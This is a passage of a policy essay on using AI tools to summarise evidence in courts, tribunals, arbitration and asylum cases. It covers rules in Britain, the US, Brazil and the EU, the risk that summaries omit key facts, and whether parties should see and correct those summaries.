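Judges in the immigration tribunal may likewise use a restricted version of Copilot to summarise but not to analyse. Eastern Eye reports that in a training video, Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, described using it to summarise the background, witness statements and arguments so that judges arrive at the hearing better prepared. Judges can also have it put its list of disputed issues into the decision template.

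That last use comes close to analysis. In the Orme case, a tool might list two disputed issues, whether she agreed to the fee and whether she received the default notice. But the case may depend on a third, whether Tarn sent the notice to her current address, which neither side mentions in its statement. If the template has headings only for the first two, the judge could write a careful decision under each and never address the third.

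Judges may also ask the tool whether a finished decision deals fully with the evidence and submissions. This resembles the check of a draft against the file that the European Commission would exempt, and it could catch an overlooked document. But the tool has to compare the decision with the documents themselves, because a check against its own summaries would miss anything the summaries left out.

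### Guidance and chambers' rules in the United States

The US federal courts issued interim guidance on AI to all judges and staff on 31 July 2025, which the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described in a letter to the Senate. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It also recommends that users independently verify all AI output and consider whether to disclose their use of AI and to whom. The Office calls these suggestions temporary and leaves it to individual courts to define which tasks approved tools may do.

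Local practice varies. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy. Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* describes a survey in which about a third of the judges allow AI in their chambers, nearly a quarter have no official policy, and 61.1% had not been offered training or didn't know whether they had been. World Journal's *費城聯邦法官試用AI輔助審案 引發疑慮* reports that about 25 judges from Pennsylvania and nearby states have joined a University of Pennsylvania project that provides training and support, and that some of them use AI to summarise the facts of cases.

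The most concrete rules came from two judges whose staff had already made serious mistakes. Judge Wingate now requires a second clerk's review and printed copies of the cited rulings. Judge Neals banned AI drafting and introduced several levels of review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

A second reader can help check the facts as well as the law if they open the case file. Even if staff attached a printout of the evidence behind each finding, it wouldn't include a document that the draft never mentions.

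Neither judge's published rules require staff to keep the AI's output, which an appeal court might need to find out how an error arose.

### South Korea and Brazil

In February 2025, a study group of judges in South Korea published advisory guidelines on AI in the courts. The guidelines treat AI as an aid and leave the decision, and responsibility for it, with the judge, much as the British and American guidance does.

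Brazil went further in March 2025, when its National Council of Justice, which supervises most of the country's courts, adopted the binding Resolution 615. It sorts AI tools by risk. Tools that produce supporting text for a judge are low-risk if the judge supervises the work and decides on the final version. Tools that assess whether evidence is adequate, or how much weight it deserves, are high-risk.

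Brazilian judges may choose whether to mention in a ruling that they used generative AI to help write it, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. This is a useful compromise for a court that doesn't want arguments about AI in every case. If an error turns up later, an auditor can find other rulings written with the same tool. But if the judge doesn't mention AI, the parties still don't know there is anything to look for, and the record helps much less if nobody keeps the AI's summary.

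### Can a tool summarise without analysing?

British judges may use AI to summarise but shouldn't use it for analysis. The European Commission would exempt a neutral summary of an asylum interview but not one that assesses credibility. Both rules depend on the difference between reporting evidence and judging it.

The difference between reporting evidence and making a judgment is fairly clear in a summary. "The landlord says Ms Orme moved out on 28 April" reports evidence. "Tarn's notice was therefore invalid" applies the law, and "her account is unconvincing" assesses credibility. A reviewer can recognise the last two kinds of sentence without opening the file, and a developer can instruct the tool not to write them.

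The position is much less clear for what a summary leaves out. Reducing 600 pages to two means dropping nearly everything, and somebody has to apply the law to decide which facts matter. The landlord's letter seems trivial unless the reader knows that a default notice must go to the borrower's current address. A summary can be accurate and neutral in every sentence and still favour Tarn by omitting the letter.

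The Commission's draft examples treat omissions inconsistently. In the asylum section, software that sorts documents into folders is exempt as a narrow procedural tool if it does so without ranking them by importance "or omitting any items". A neutral summary is also exempt, as preparation, although every summary omits something. A summary loses its exemption if it adds elements that the applicant didn't mention, assesses credibility, or links the statements to the law, but the draft doesn't list omissions, such as leaving out a second arrest. A tool that often leaves out such facts might still fail the general condition that an exempt tool must not materially influence the outcome, but someone would first have to measure how often this happens.

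A rule against analysis can't guarantee neutrality, but it is still worth having because it keeps the most obvious overreach out of the summary. A court can reduce the tool's discretion by deciding in advance what every summary must include. For a loan dispute, the list might require every address and date in the file, even those the tool would otherwise leave out. Lawyers and judges would make most of the legal choices openly when they write the list, and other people could criticise it. Summaries would still miss unusual facts that the list doesn't cover.

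### Showing the summary to the parties

The people in a case can often spot omissions that nobody else would notice. If the court showed Ms Orme the sentence "Tarn posted a default notice on 7 May 2024", she could reply from memory in a minute that she had already moved, without searching 600 pages.

In a dispute with two active sides, each has a reason to look for missing facts that help its own case. Together they may cover most of what matters, though they can overlook a document that neither thinks important. This check fails when one side is absent, as in most of the Los Angeles debt cases. People without lawyers may not realise which facts are material, and someone who doesn't read the language needs a translation first.

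#### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that runs private dispute resolution, has built this kind of check into its procedure. Since November 2025 it has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes if both parties agree to use it and to have the case decided on documents alone. The AI reads the submissions and summarises the claims, and the parties confirm or correct the summary. The AI then analyses the dispute and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award.

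The order of these steps is the best feature of the design. A party can point out a missing claim before the AI bases any reasoning on the error, whereas a judge who corrects a finished draft has to work out what else the mistake affected. However, the check does not catch errors the AI makes later. A contractor might confirm that the AI has its claim for late payment right without finding out that the AI later overlooked a delivery note. The human arbitrator still has to compare the draft with the evidence.

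Savings in time and cost would be poor evidence of accuracy. The AAA could provide much better evidence by publishing how many accounts the parties correct, how many errors the arbitrators find afterwards, and how many of those errors the parties had missed. Even good results might not carry over to public tribunals, because construction companies usually have lawyers and the companies in these cases chose the process.

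In the EU, a tool like this would be high-risk, because the European Commission includes arbitration that produces binding awards in that category. For out-of-court consumer disputes, 2025 amendments to a separate directive require that the parties be told when the decision-making process uses automated means and be able to request a human review of the outcome. The amendments also cover software that isn't AI.

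#### Asylum applicants

*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office doesn't tell asylum applicants in Britain that it uses AI in their cases, and that applicants can't see or correct the AI summary. Alsherif works for Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools. The briefing adds that the department has refused to release the instructions it gives the model and has published neither a data protection assessment nor an equality assessment.

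Alsherif and Deen also report that caseworkers don't have to verify AI output against the original material. This and the minister's statement that officials must read all the evidence can both be true, because an official can read the transcript and the summary without comparing them line by line.

Letting applicants correct a summary of their case would not require a new kind of procedure. EU asylum law already lets them comment on mistakes and misunderstandings in the report or transcript of their interview before the authority decides, and British applicants can send corrections to their interview record. A two-page summary is much quicker to check than a 50-page transcript. If an official reads the summary first, the case for letting the applicant correct it is at least as strong as it is for the transcript.

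### Data-protection rights

Data-protection law gives people another way to correct a summary. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version, personal data must be accurate, and an organisation must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that aren't. A person can ask for a copy of their data and have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement. People can therefore challenge omissions as well as misreadings, though whether data are incomplete depends on what the organisation uses them for.

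Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice show how this might work for an AI summary. In *YS and Others* (2014), people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see internal documents in which officials explained the proposed decisions. The Court held that the facts about the applicants in those documents were personal data, but the legal analysis was not. An AI summary of an interview consists almost entirely of facts about the applicant, so it should count as personal data.

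*Nowak* (2017) concerned a trainee accountant's exam script. The Court held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so a candidate can't use the right of correction to improve wrong answers after the exam. The data would be inaccurate, however, if two candidates' scripts were mixed up. By the same reasoning, an asylum applicant can have a summary corrected if she told the interviewer "March" and the tool wrote "May", but not if the tool recorded her answer correctly and she now remembers a different month.

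Immigration status doesn't remove these rights. In *Deldits* (2025), the Court required the Hungarian asylum authority to correct a refugee's recorded gender when it was inaccurate.

The practical obstacles are greater than the legal ones. Applicants who don't know that a summary exists have no reason to ask for it. The Home Office usually has a month to answer a request, and may have decided the claim by then. Under British law, it can also withhold data if disclosure would be likely to harm immigration control. That exception doesn't limit the right to correct data, but applicants will find it hard to correct a summary they haven't read.

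In Britain, the rights to see and correct data don't apply to data that a judge processes in a judicial capacity, which protects judges from having to defend their notes while they are deciding a case. An applicant might therefore be able to correct the Home Office's summary but not the outline that an immigration judge makes with Copilot when hearing her appeal. She would have to correct the judge's understanding through evidence and argument, without knowing what the outline contains.

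In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 lets citizens and permanent residents ask a federal agency to amend inaccurate records about them. A veteran could try to use it to correct an AI summary of their medical records. The Act does not cover most asylum seekers or records held by the federal courts.

### The case against disclosure

Disclosure takes time because someone has to send the summary, wait for comments and deal with them, and applicants may need an interpreter. The extra work for officials may be tolerable. In the Home Office pilot, a summary saved 23 minutes per case. If each objection took half an hour to resolve, that saving would disappear only if about three quarters of applicants objected. But this calculation leaves out the time that lawyers and interpreters spend, and a week's wait for comments matters more in an urgent case, such as a challenge to detention, than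 in one that has already been pending for a year.

A second worry is satellite disputes, meaning arguments about the procedure instead of the case itself. A party might demand the prompt, the earlier versions and the name of the model, or appeal over a factual error that did not affect the decision. Wealthier parties could use such demands to wear down their opponents. But secrecy can also cause satellite disputes, as the long argument over Judge Wingate's withdrawn order showed. A court could limit these disputes by letting parties correct the summary but not argue separately about the software.

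Judges also need some privacy to think. A list of issues made halfway through a case may show which way a judge is leaning, and parties would study it for clues. This is a good reason to keep a judge's own questions and drafts private. It applies much less to a summary that a tool makes before anyone has considered the evidence, because that summary doesn't reflect the judge's thinking.

A notice that AI may have helped is easy to provide but has little value as a check. Ms Orme can't learn from it that the landlord's letter is missing, and if every letter from an agency carries the same sentence, people will stop reading it. It may even encourage objections to accurate summaries. To find errors, the parties need the text, preferably with source links.

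Letting applicants see the summary might also tempt some of them to change their story. An agency can deal with that by asking them to point to the part of the transcript or recording that supports each correction. Anything the applicant didn't say at the interview would go into the file as new evidence, with its date, and the decision-maker could ask why it came late.

Asking parties to confirm a summary is meant to protect them, but it can also make an appeal harder. Suppose an applicant without a lawyer signs a summary that omits her second arrest, and the Home Office refuses her claim. Under the English rules on errors of fact, she can't rely on a mistake for which she or her advisers were responsible, and the Home Office could argue that she approved the summary. Any rule that invites parties to check a summary should therefore state that silence or a signature doesn't count as agreement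 that it is complete.
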